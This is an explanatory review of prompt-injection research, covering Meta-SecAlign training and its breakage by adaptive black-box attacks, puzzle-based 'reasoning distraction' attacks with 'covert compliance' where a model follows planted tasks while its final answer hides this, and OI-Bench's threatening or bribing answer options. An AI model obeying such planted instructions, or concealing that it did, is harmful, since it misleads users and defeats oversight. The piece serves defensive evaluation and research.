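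The third change is that the undefended model writes both answers in each pair. SecAlign took them from the Alpaca dataset, whose answers originally came from a much older OpenAI model, so training a newer model to prefer them also teaches it their style. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model's answer to the clean input becomes the chosen response, and its answer to the planted task becomes the rejected one. The defended model can then learn which task to answer without also learning a new way of writing. According to the first version of the paper, utility suffered without both this change and the random placement, especially in agent tasks. The method copies the undefended model's mistakes into the chosen responses, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it improves performance on tasks the model already gets wrong.

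Training the 70B model on 19,157 pairs took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. As in SecAlign, the original weights stay fixed and training adds a small correction, so that a layer's weight matrix becomes

$$W_{\text{defended}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the team set to 8. A developer can lower $\alpha$ after training to get a model between the defended and undefended ones, and setting it to zero removes the correction. When the team varied $\alpha$ on the 70B model, average ASR fell as $\alpha$ rose and average utility barely changed, so there is little reason to choose a value below 8.

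### Results on fixed tests

The team tested the 70B model on benchmarks it was not trained on. SEP, the benchmark by Zverev and colleagues, has 9,160 cases, and an attack counts as successful here if any of six handwritten versions works. TaskTracker is a similar test with 31,000 cases. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 tasks that need tools, such as reading messages or booking travel, and pairs them with planted tasks to make 949 attack cases. WASP tests an agent that browses websites.

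| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, general requests | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Utility, SEP | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| Utility, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Utility, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| ASR, AlpacaFarm | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ASR, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| ASR, TaskTracker | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ASR, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
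| ASR, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| ASR, WASP | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

SecAlign's ASR on AgentDojo was zero, but the model completed only six of the 97 ordinary tasks, so it may have avoided harmful actions only because it could hardly use its tools. Its perfect score on InjecAgent may have the same explanation.

Meta-SecAlign kept its utility and had low attack success rates, even though it was trained only on short written tasks, with no tool calls or web pages. Its scores on academic tests hardly changed. The largest drop was two points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and this is well within the margin of error.

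AgentDojo utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5% because the training happened to fix two faults in the undefended Llama model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. Chen and colleagues could not establish why the training fixed them. The defence does not improve utility in general, and on three other models, including Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo utility fell by one or two points.

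In the agent tests in the table, the software repeated the user's request after each tool output, which helped the model resist attacks. Without this reminder, Meta-SecAlign's ASR was 2.3% on AgentDojo and 2.1% on InjecAgent, compared with 23.0% and 86.0% for the undefended model. So the low rates were mostly due to the training.

Like SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign made the model better at treating instructions as text. In a similar rewriting test with 804 sentences, the undefended 70B model produced a correct paraphrase 19.8% of the time, and the defended model did so 78.9% of the time.

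Some commercial models did far worse on SEP. GPT-5 had an ASR of 52.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%, though both were below 3% on AgentDojo. SEP's planted tasks are mostly harmless questions, and developers may have concentrated on defending against harmful tool calls. Chen and colleagues offer these figures only as a rough guide, because commercial services may include hidden filters and handle data differently.

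### Results against adaptive attacks

Meta-SecAlign-70B did much worse in the paper's own white-box test. GCG succeeded in 47.1% of the same 208 AlpacaFarm cases where handwritten attacks had succeeded in 0.5%. The new recipe was only modestly more secure than the earlier SecAlign recipe, which had a rate of 53.8% when applied to the same underlying model. The 8B model did better, at 20.7%. A more capable model may be harder to defend because it is better at following all kinds of instructions. Among the three undefended Llama models the team compared, the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark.

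Attackers without access to the weights were even more successful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. *SecPO* (Chen and colleagues) then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B with the Meta-SecAlign recipe and attacked them with three black-box methods. Genetic search and TAP use a language model to propose and revise planted texts, and could try up to 800 per case. PISmith trains a small attacking model against the defended one, and then has ten attempts per case.

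| ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.1% | 1.8% | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| SEP, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 100% | 93.7% |
| SEP, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 100% | 90.1% |
| SEP, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 94.0% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | – | – | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search | – | – | 81.3% | 78.8% |

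On AgentDojo, the defence made almost no difference to how often an adaptive attacker succeeded. The attacks worked in 63 of 80 cases (78.8%) with the defence and 65 (81.3%) without it, a gap that could easily be chance. With the defence, the fixed attack had succeeded in only 2.2% of cases. That test covered all 949 cases, but the choice of cases cannot explain the jump to 78.8%. The fixed attack succeeded about 21 times in all, so even if all of those successes were among the 80 cases, its success rate on them would be only 26%.

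The team that reported these figures was proposing a replacement for Meta-SecAlign, so it had an interest in showing Meta-SecAlign's weakness. But two of the team's members, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, had also worked on Meta-SecAlign, and Nasr and colleagues, a largely different team, had already broken it.

### Why a fixed test can come out near zero

A fixed test can only underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Let $s(x, a)$ be 1 if the planted text $a$ succeeds in case $x$, and 0 otherwise. If the tester tries a fixed list of texts $A$ on $N$ cases, and $T$ is the set of all texts that an attacker could plant, then

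$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a \in A} s(x_i, a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a \in T} s(x_i, a).$$

The left side is the ASR in the fixed test, and the right side is the ASR of an ideal attacker. The inequality holds because $A$ is part of $T$, but nothing limits the size of the gap. In the SEP test, $A$ has six members per case and $T$ is practically endless. An adaptive attack also falls short of the right side, but it usually comes much closer because it uses the model's responses to decide where in $T$ to look next.

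Part of the gap may come from the number of attempts alone. If the six fixed texts each had the same independent chance of success, an ASR of 1.8% would mean about 0.3% per attempt, and 800 attempts would succeed in 91% of cases. Genetic search succeeded in 89.1%, but the match is partly luck, since cases differ in difficulty and a text that fails once will usually fail again. By the same arithmetic, PISmith's ten attempts should have succeeded in about 3% of cases, but they succeeded in 95.1%, so most of its advantage must come from what the attacking model had already learned about the defended one.

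The six fixed texts are also unusually easy for this defence because they resemble its training attacks. Meta-SecAlign was trained on planted tasks placed before or after the data, some laid out like a new conversation turn, and the SEP attacks take similar forms with different wording. Ye and colleagues' warning applies here, since a model can pass such a test by recognising the pattern. Nasr and colleagues add that overfitting does more harm in security than elsewhere in machine learning. Elsewhere, a model overfitted to common cases is still useful for those cases, but an attacker can avoid the cases a defence has learned.

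A fixed test with less familiar attacks would have exposed the weakness. One such test is DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks with stronger planted instructions. On the 1,838 DTaP cases that Chen and colleagues ran for *SecPO*, Meta-SecAlign lowered Qwen3.6-27B's ASR from 50.8% to 45.9%. In the 481 cases where the planted instruction concerned what the user had asked about, the ASR fell from 58.8% to 55.1%. Planted instructions on the user's topic are rare in Meta-SecAlign's training data because the recipe still draws the planted task at random. The recipe helped more in the 123 cases with several injections, where it lowered the ASR from 51.2% to 33.3%.

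### What a sound test needs

Attacks used to test a defence should be adapted to the defended model. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of running a generic method such as GCG with a small budget and no changes for the defence. Access to the weights is also a poor measure of an attack's strength, because GCG can be weak even when it searches against the defended weights. Its ASR of 20.7% on the 8B model is far below what the black-box methods achieved in the *SecPO* tests, although the target there was different. Search methods that follow gradients (the calculated effect of small changes) work well on images but are unreliable on text, where changing one word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

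People should also attack the model, because it may withstand automated attacks and still be vulnerable to others. In a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

A test should also state its budget, including the number of attempts per case. Budgets are hard to compare even when papers report them. The GCG test of Meta-SecAlign allowed up to 256,000 candidate texts per case, but scoring a candidate only requires calculating the probability of one word. An attempt in the adaptive AgentDojo test is a complete run of the agent, with several tool calls. Small changes in a fixed test can also affect its results. GPT-4o's ASR on SEP was 14.8% in the first version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, which placed attacks in two positions, and 37.4% in the revision,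 which used six attacks and judged success differently.

It is easy to misjudge whether an attack succeeded. The official SEP rule counts an attack as successful if the witness word, the expected answer to the planted task, appears anywhere in the output, even inside another word, as "cat" does in "indicate". For *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers from their adaptive tests by hand and found that the rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks and had missed no real successes.

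They replaced the rule with a stricter one. After the witness word appears, three language models each judge the answer three times, and the attack counts as a success only if they conclude all nine times that the model followed the planted instruction. This rule made no errors on the same 1,024 answers, so its true error rate on answers like these is probably below about 0.3%.

An error rate of 6.5% hardly matters when the ASR is 90%, but it can greatly distort an ASR of 2%. For Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, the Meta-SecAlign paper reports an ASR of 6.4% on the fixed SEP test, while *SecPO* reports 2.9%. The two papers report identical scores for it on several other benchmarks, so they probably tested the same model. The Meta-SecAlign revision had already stopped counting words that appear inside other words. The remaining difference may come from answers that quote the planted instruction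 without following it, which only the judges in *SecPO* could rule out.

Judging errors distort results more when attacks are adaptive. If a search tries up to 800 texts and stops at the first success, one text wrongly judged successful is enough to count the case as a failure of the defence. If the search also uses the judge's scores to improve its texts, it may find texts that fool the judge instead of the defended model. Nasr and colleagues, who checked all their successful attacks by hand, warn that automatic judges have this weakness because they are also machine-learning models.

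### Do these tests assume too strong an attacker?

Defenders can reply that real attackers have less access and less patience. Chen and colleagues call GCG's attacker "unrealistically strong" because it needs the model's weights. This is fair for most commercial models, but Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so anyone attacking a product built on it could have them. *SecPO*, by the same team, excludes attackers with access to the weights partly because gradient methods produce unreadable strings that a simple filter can catch. Neither argument applies to the three black-box attacks, which need no weights and use ordinary language.

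The black-box tests also make assumptions that favour the attacker. *SecPO* assumes that the attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding data and the format in which the model receives them. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't know what a visitor will ask an agent to do there. The searches also tune a separate text for each case, so their results don't show how often one text would work on many different users. *PISmith* weakens these objections somewhat, because its attacking model was trained on 100 examples from a different dataset and still succeeded on nearly all the SEP cases. That training required many attempts against the defended model, which a commercial provider might notice and block, but an attacker can make them privately if the model is public.

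The attack's budget is a weaker objection. Against Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo with no defence, the median successful attack took 13 attempts and cost $0.43. With Meta-SecAlign, it took 53 attempts and cost $2.56. That is about six times as expensive, but $2.56 would not deter an attacker who expected to steal a password or a company's files. The *SecPO* team's later version of the attack uses cheaper models, and testing all 80 cases with it costs less than $200 even if every attempt fails.

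Nasr and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power in principle. They want to know whether a defence works, and treat how much computing power it takes to break it as a separate question. They accept that some security rests on computation, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. But in their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't offer comparable security.

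The effort an attack takes still matters to a developer deciding whether to use Meta-SecAlign, because many attackers will copy a known injection and try it once. The fixed tests approximate that attacker, and on AgentDojo the training cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2% with little loss of utility. Chen and colleagues concede in the revised paper that the model remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt and that prompt injection is not solved. They cite *SecPO*, which changes DPO's reference model and trains on stronger attacks, as one attempt to fix this.

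## Unrelated puzzles in the prompt: SFT and DPO for reasoning models

The tests of SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign mostly used planted text that asks for something short. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested longer tasks on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They planted an unrelated maths, coding or logic task in the prompt and measured how often the model still got its original task right. They call the planted task's effect "reasoning distraction". They then trained a defence with DPO alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by DPO. DPO alone gave almost no protection, although it had worked well for SecAlign.

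### The attack and its effects

The planted text combines a puzzle with instructions on what the model should do with its answer to the real task. The five types of puzzle are problems from the 2025 AIME (an American mathematics competition), programming-contest tasks, logic grids, sequences of brackets to complete, and random sums. For comparison, the team also planted injections with no puzzle, in four handwritten forms, and averaged the results.

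The six models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four small models with at most about eight billion parameters. The evaluation used five benchmarks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions about its form. BFCL V3 tests tool calls, and JudgeLM tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. The results are accuracies on the real task, so a higher number means the attack was less effective.

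| Qwen-3-8B, accuracy | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | IFEval | BFCL V3 | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 84.0% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Simple sum | below 1% | 21.6% | 37.6% | 43.6% | below 1% |
| Competition maths | 3.45% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 43.0% | 1.87% |
| Coding | 12.8% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.3% | 1.47% |
| Logic grid | 2.60% | 13.0% | 43.7% | 38.6% | 2.71% |
| Brackets | 1.21% | 8.50% | 30.4% | 49.2% | below 1% |
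| Injection, no puzzle | 1.56% | 9.23% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 1.02% |

MMLU-Redux questions have four options, so a model that was merely confused and guessing would get about 25% right. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy of 3.45% means that it was usually following the note's instruction to choose a fifth option, E.

Simple puzzles worked about as well as hard ones. On MATH-500, a sum lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 98.0% to 74.4%, while a competition problem lowered it only to 95.7%. Difficulty may still matter when it makes the model write too much. On IFEval, DeepSeek-Llama-8B scored 35.2% with a planted sum and 10.2% with a planted coding task. With the coding task, its responses averaged 28,718 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many of them probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

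Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning itself destabilises the model, however hard the puzzle. The last row of the table doesn't support this for exam questions, where an injection with no puzzle did as much harm as one with a puzzle. The tool-use results do fit their account, since the plain injections left Qwen-3-8B's score on BFCL V3 almost unchanged, while the puzzles cut it by 6 to 19 points.

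The models differed widely in robustness. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to no lower than 84.9%, but it still lost almost 29 points on MATH-500 when the puzzle was a logic grid. Qwen-3-4B was generally more robust than the larger Qwen-3-8B. Averaged over the tests, accuracy dropped by 60.4 points when the planted text came at the end of the prompt, 52.5 in the middle and 48.7 at the start.

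### Does reasoning make models easier to distract?

All six models came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Later studies have measured related effects, mostly with distractors that contain no commands.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 field experiment with a graduate economics exam, 38 models answered questions with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode, although the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared vision-language models to versions of the same models trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned irrelevant visual details more often, and often used them as evidence for a wrong answer. In *Extraneous Cognitive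 Load in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a harmless counting or arithmetic task to the prompt also lowered the accuracy of five models on the main problem.

Some training meant to improve reasoning may make models easier to distract. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), from before and after RLVR. The column headings in their results table contradict its caption. Ai2's model page for *OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO* (2024) reports MATH scores of 30.3% before RLVR and 32.5% after, but the table lists these two numbers under the opposite headings, so the headings are wrong. With the headings corrected, the version with RLVR did worse under all five distractors on both benchmarks. On the exam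 questions with a planted sum, it scored 0.68%, against 9.66% for the version without RLVR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR rewards persistence, so the model also persists with the wrong task. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one pair of small models.

A study with no attacker gives some idea of how much damage the planted command does. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant documents, old chat histories or passages written to resemble the question to 11 existing benchmarks. The lookalike passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. But an updated DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 81.6% to 76.3% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam. In the Amazon study, the earlier DeepSeek-R1 had lost nearly all its accuracy on MMLU-Redux. The exams and model versions differ, but the gap is so wide that the command probably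 caused most of the harm on exam questions.

### Covert compliance

A user who sees only the final answer may not notice that a puzzle has diverted the model. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to sort the distracted responses into three patterns:

- In implicit compliance, the reasoning turns to the planted task without remarking that it conflicts with the real one.
- In overt compliance, both the reasoning and the final answer acknowledge the planted instruction.
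- In covert compliance, the reasoning shows the model carrying out the planted instruction, but the final answer reads as if it came from the original question alone.

| Share of distracted responses | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 39% | 42% |
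| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 44% | 2% | 54% |

The percentages exclude responses where the model stayed on task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom followed the planted text on exam questions, so its 30% there covers very few answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed it almost every time on several benchmarks, so covert compliance was probably its usual behaviour.

There is little evidence that the model means to deceive, although the word "covert" suggests it does. At least one of the planted instructions told the model not to mention it, so the model may have left it out of the final answer only because it was obeying. An answer that is just a letter or a pair of scores also leaves little room for disclosure. Whatever the cause, users of many products would not see the manipulation, because those products hide the reasoning and show only the answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning has a better chance of catching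 the attack.

An attack can also go unnoticed when an agent does both the planted task and the real one. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average. GPT-5 often treated instructions planted in files and tool outputs as necessary steps and carried them out. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work could easily miss the attack. The Amazon study would not count a run in which the model did both tasks as a successful attack, because it requires the model to fail at its real task.

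### Building the defence data

SecAlign's preference pairs were built from an existing dataset simply by joining strings. Reasoning models need examples that include the reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues produced theirs in several steps.

1. Take prompts from the Tülu 3 collection, a public dataset for fine-tuning, and insert a distractor of random type at a random position.
2. Have three models (Qwen-3-30B Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4-reasoning) answer each prompt three times.
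3. Have GPT-OSS-120B compare each response with a known good answer, score it from 0 to 4 and note whether the planted text influenced it. A response with a score of 4 and no sign of distraction can become a chosen response. One with a score of 0 can become a rejected response.
4. Discard the prompts that every model handled well, because they teach little.
5. For DPO, keep only pairs whose chosen response is better in four respects: faithfulness, correct steps, completeness and conciseness. A language model and paid human annotators, nine to a pair, check this. The best 500 pairs each from mathematics, coding and instruction following make up the 1,500 preference pairs.
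6. For SFT, rank the good responses by how many of their sentences advance the solution and how many relate to the question. The top 5,100 become the training set.

The judge is a possible weakness because GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the responses and then graded all of them. The scores are also ambiguous, since a 0 can mean either that the model followed the puzzle or that it got the real task wrong. Some pairs may therefore contrast a right answer with a wrong one and provide little training against distraction. The filtering prompt printed in the paper's appendix also contains a stray request to complete a sequence of brackets, which is one of the study's own distractors. This may be a copying error, but if the judge received that prompt, it was exposed to the same kind of attack that the filtering was meant to help prevent.

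### DPO alone, SFT alone, and both in sequence

Zhang and colleagues trained the four small models in each of the three ways. When DPO followed SFT, the SFT model was the reference model. They tested the trained models with competition maths, coding and logic puzzles, always placed in the middle of the prompt. The table averages over the three puzzle types, and its last column shows the accuracy of each model trained with SFT and then DPO when no puzzle is planted.

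| Qwen-3-8B, accuracy | Undefended | DPO alone | SFT alone | SFT then DPO | SFT then DPO, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| MATH-500 | 28.3% | 27.7% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 93.2% |
| IFEval | 37.1% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 46.8% | 85.6% |
| BFCL V3 | 31.5% | 31.5% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| JudgeLM | 5.8% | 4.2% | 54.1% | 57.3% | 69.2% |

The paper's conclusion describes the first row as a rise in an "AIME score" from 4.9% to 57.8%. The figures are accuracies on MMLU-Redux, and 4.9% is the score after DPO alone, so the defence's improvement should be measured from 4.5%.

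SFT produced nearly all of the improvement. It restored tool use almost completely, but the model trained with both SFT and DPO still lost 24 points on MMLU-Redux when the puzzles were present. Without an attack, this model scored within about two points of the undefended one on every benchmark, so its gains under attack came from resistance to distraction rather than from greater general capability.

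DPO alone lowered accuracy in 12 of the 20 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks, with an average loss of about half a point. The paper's description of this as "the most modest gains" overstates the result. Adding DPO after SFT raised accuracy by about one point on average. The largest gain was on JudgeLM with Phi-4-reasoning-mini, from 10.3% to 15.2%.

| MMLU-Redux under distraction | Undefended | DPO alone | SFT alone | SFT then DPO |
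|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |

SFT helped DeepSeek-Llama-8B much less than the others, and on JudgeLM its accuracy under attack fell from 5.2% to 2.0%. After both stages, its average score on IFEval across the three puzzle types was 18.9%, a gain of 2.2 points. The paper's main table gives 56.6%, a gain of 39.9 points, because it adds the three scores instead of averaging them. No model gained as much as 10 points on IFEval, even though instruction following was one of the three subjects in the training data.

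SFT doesn't always help against distractors. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on their own training set of problems with irrelevant material, and robustness mostly got worse. With lookalike passages, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 24.6 to 16.7 after SFT. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning on the same data, where the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying useful information during reasoning raised it to 33.4.

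The two studies may disagree because they set different problems. In the Amazon study, much of the damage came from obeying a command, and a model can learn not to do that from a few thousand examples. Lee and colleagues' models had to decide which passages were relevant, a skill that SFT on other models' answers may not teach. The reinforcement learning result suggests that RLVR's bad effect on OLMo depends on what the model trains on, since a model rewarded only on clean prompts never has to learn when to ignore a problem.

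### Why DPO alone may have failed

None of the explanations below has a direct test behind it, but some fit the results better than others.

The DPO set had only 1,500 pairs, while SFT had more than three times as many examples and Meta-SecAlign had 19,157 pairs. The amount of data therefore confounds the comparison between the methods. Training SFT on only the 1,500 chosen responses would control for this. If SFT still worked, the number of examples could not explain the difference between the methods.

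Other models wrote all the responses. DPO widens the gap in probability between two stored responses, which may not affect what the model in training writes if it would never have written either one. This can't be a sufficient explanation, because SecAlign's responses also came from a source other than the model in training. But those responses were short, and the three base models in its tests had already been through ordinary SFT.

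The length of the responses could matter in a way that follows from the loss. DPO adds up log-probabilities over every token, so small changes across a long response produce a large margin. Suppose both responses are 2,000 tokens long and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in SecAlign. If training makes each token of the chosen response about 2.5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 2.5% less likely, the margin is roughly

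$$0.1 \times \big[2000 \times 0.025 - 2000 \times (-0.025)\big] = 10.$$

The loss is then about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence on the weights. Yet a change of 2.5% would rarely alter the few tokens that determine whether the model takes up the puzzle. The loss could fall nearly to zero because the model had learned a slightly different writing style. Pairs filtered for conciseness would differ in style in this way.

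The fourth explanation is that the undefended model rarely gives the good answer, so DPO can shift the odds towards it and still leave the bad answer more likely. This fits Qwen-3-8B on MMLU-Redux, where only 4.5% of the undefended model's answers were right, but not DeepSeek-Llama-8B on MATH-500, where 77.9% were right despite the puzzles. DPO alone lowered that second score slightly, while SFT raised it to 81.9%. If a poor starting point were the whole problem, DPO should also have helped much more after SFT.

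Perhaps the DPO run changed the models very little. Qwen-3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux with nothing planted went from 84.0% to 83.6%, so there is no sign of the damage that likelihood displacement can do. With competition maths planted, a judge model still found distraction in 93.7% of its reasoning after DPO, compared with 17.5% after SFT. A learning rate that was too low or a run that was too short would produce this pattern, and so would long responses that satisfied the loss too early. Large margins recorded during training would point to response length, and margins near zero would point to too little training.

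Preference tuning can change how a model behaves under distraction, sometimes for the worse. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared OLMo 2 7B before and after its developers' ordinary DPO stage. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests much more often, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor.

### Familiar puzzles and a fixed attack

The defended models were trained on all five types of puzzle and tested on only three of these, with the same sources and wording. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so some of the test puzzles had very likely appeared in training. A model could do well by recognising the phrases that introduce a puzzle, without learning to stay on its own task. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems with strong distractors, and performance also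 improved on problems unlike the training set. This gives some reason to expect that the defended models learned more than to recognise those phrases, but the distractors in that study were irrelevant facts and contained no commands.

The position of the puzzle also favoured the defence. Zhang and colleagues, citing limited resources, tested the trained models only with the puzzle in the middle of the prompt, although a puzzle at the end had harmed undefended models most. They did not test the trained models on plain injections either, so it is unclear whether the training would stop a bare command, which had been just as harmful on exam questions.

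The paper doesn't include an adaptive attack, even in its appendices. Every model got the same puzzles and notes, and nobody revised them after seeing how the defended models responded. Meta-SecAlign had looked far stronger than this defence on fixed tests, but black-box attackers who could revise their text still beat it in most cases. An attacker who tried other kinds of task, or other ways of linking the puzzle to the question, would probably push Qwen-3-8B's accuracy well below 57.8%.

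## Misleading answer options, false memories and persuasion

Answer options, stored memories and another speaker's arguments are often sound, and a model may need them for its task, unlike an unrelated puzzle. A defence against misleading text of this kind therefore has to do more than train the model to ignore it.

### Orders hidden among the options

OI-Bench contains 3,000 multiple-choice questions, a thousand each from MMLU (academic knowledge), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage). Liou and colleagues added a misleading fifth option to each, using 16 directives that say nothing useful about the answer. The directives fall into four families:

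- Social compliance (five directives) appeals to an authority, such as a regulator, an encyclopedia or a panel of experts.
- Bonus framing (three) promises money or extra marks.
- Threat framing (four) warns of a zero score, a computer virus or violence.
- Instructional interference (four) includes flattery, a plain command, a self-contradictory instruction and text that imitates the end of the model's own reasoning.

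The team tested 12 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. Newer models may behave differently. Threats had the highest average ASR (19.8%), followed by instructional interference (13.6%), bonuses (12.7%) and social compliance (9.2%).

The specific directive mattered more than the family it belonged to. An order to disregard the question under threat of a zero score had an average attack success rate of 34.6%. The same order with a promise of extra marks reached 21.7%, while a plain command reached 6.4% and the offer of a huge cash reward only 4.2%. The order with the threat cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.7% to 1.5% and GPT-5's from 89.4% to 62.5%, although these two models were the most accurate on the plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.8%.

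The position of the directive also mattered. When Liou and colleagues swapped the extra option with one of the first four, Qwen3-8B's ASR rose from 15.6% to 40.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.1% to 31.6%. They suggest that models trained mostly on four-option questions may treat a fifth option as anomalous. The swap also moves a genuine option to fifth place, and this should be the correct answer in about a quarter of cases, so the directive's position may not explain all of the rise.

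### What the score counts

The ASR here counts every right answer that turns wrong, even when the model picks one of the ordinary options. Liou and colleagues also report the accuracy drop, which allows for changes in the other direction. If $a$ is the accuracy on plain questions, $s$ the ASR and $g$ the share of wrong answers that turn right, then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = a\,s - (1-a)\,g.$$

The two scores can give very different impressions. On the questions the team held out for testing defences, undefended Qwen3-8B had a plain accuracy of 73.3% and an ASR of 18.3%, which alone would lower accuracy by about 13 points. Yet its overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, so about half of its wrong answers must have turned right.

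The model can't have learned the right answers from a directive that contains no information about the question. Some of the answers that changed were probably guesses that any alteration to the prompt could have flipped. Others may have changed because of formatting, since the scoring script counted any answer it could not parse as wrong. An ASR of 18.3% on this benchmark therefore does not mean that the directive misled the model 18.3% of the time, and a defence could lower the figure simply by making the model's answers more consistent.

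### Defensive prompts against DPO

Liou and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3-8B. One was a defensive prompt. They wrote several short warnings, tested each against the most damaging directive and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). The chosen warning tells the model to treat the prompt as possibly adversarial and to give the best-supported answer. They also tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a related model with extra safety training.

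To provide preference pairs for DPO, three judge models sorted 426,387 responses by majority vote according to how they treated the directive. Each response either followed the directive, was partly swayed by it, ignored it, or recognised it as a trick and refused it. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

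Of the chosen responses, 5,816 refused the directive and 1,496 ignored it. Of the rejected responses, 5,816 followed it and 1,496 were partly swayed by it. This makes 7,312 pairs if each response appears once. The team used 90% of the pairs for training and 10% for validation. They put the extra option at a random position in each training question so that the model could not succeed by avoiding the letter E. They trained for one pass over the data with $\beta = 0.1$.

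About 80% of the chosen responses used here point out the planted instruction and explain why the model is not following it, which SecAlign's chosen responses do not do. This is closer to what a user would want.

The two responses in each pair presumably came from different models, because the team ran every model at temperature zero, which normally yields one response per prompt. DPO may therefore have rewarded one model's style over another's, along with its resistance to the directive.

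For comparison, the team trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO, using a judge model that rewarded answers that resisted the directive, whether or not they were correct.

The table gives results on 652 held-out questions and on two other tasks. In HelpSteer2, the model chooses the better of two responses, and in ToolE, it chooses which of ten tools suits a request. The accuracy rows are for questions with nothing planted.

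| Qwen3-8B | Undefended | Defensive prompt | Safety-trained relative | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, OI-Bench | 73.3% | 74.4% | 63.2% | 75.1% | 79.3% |
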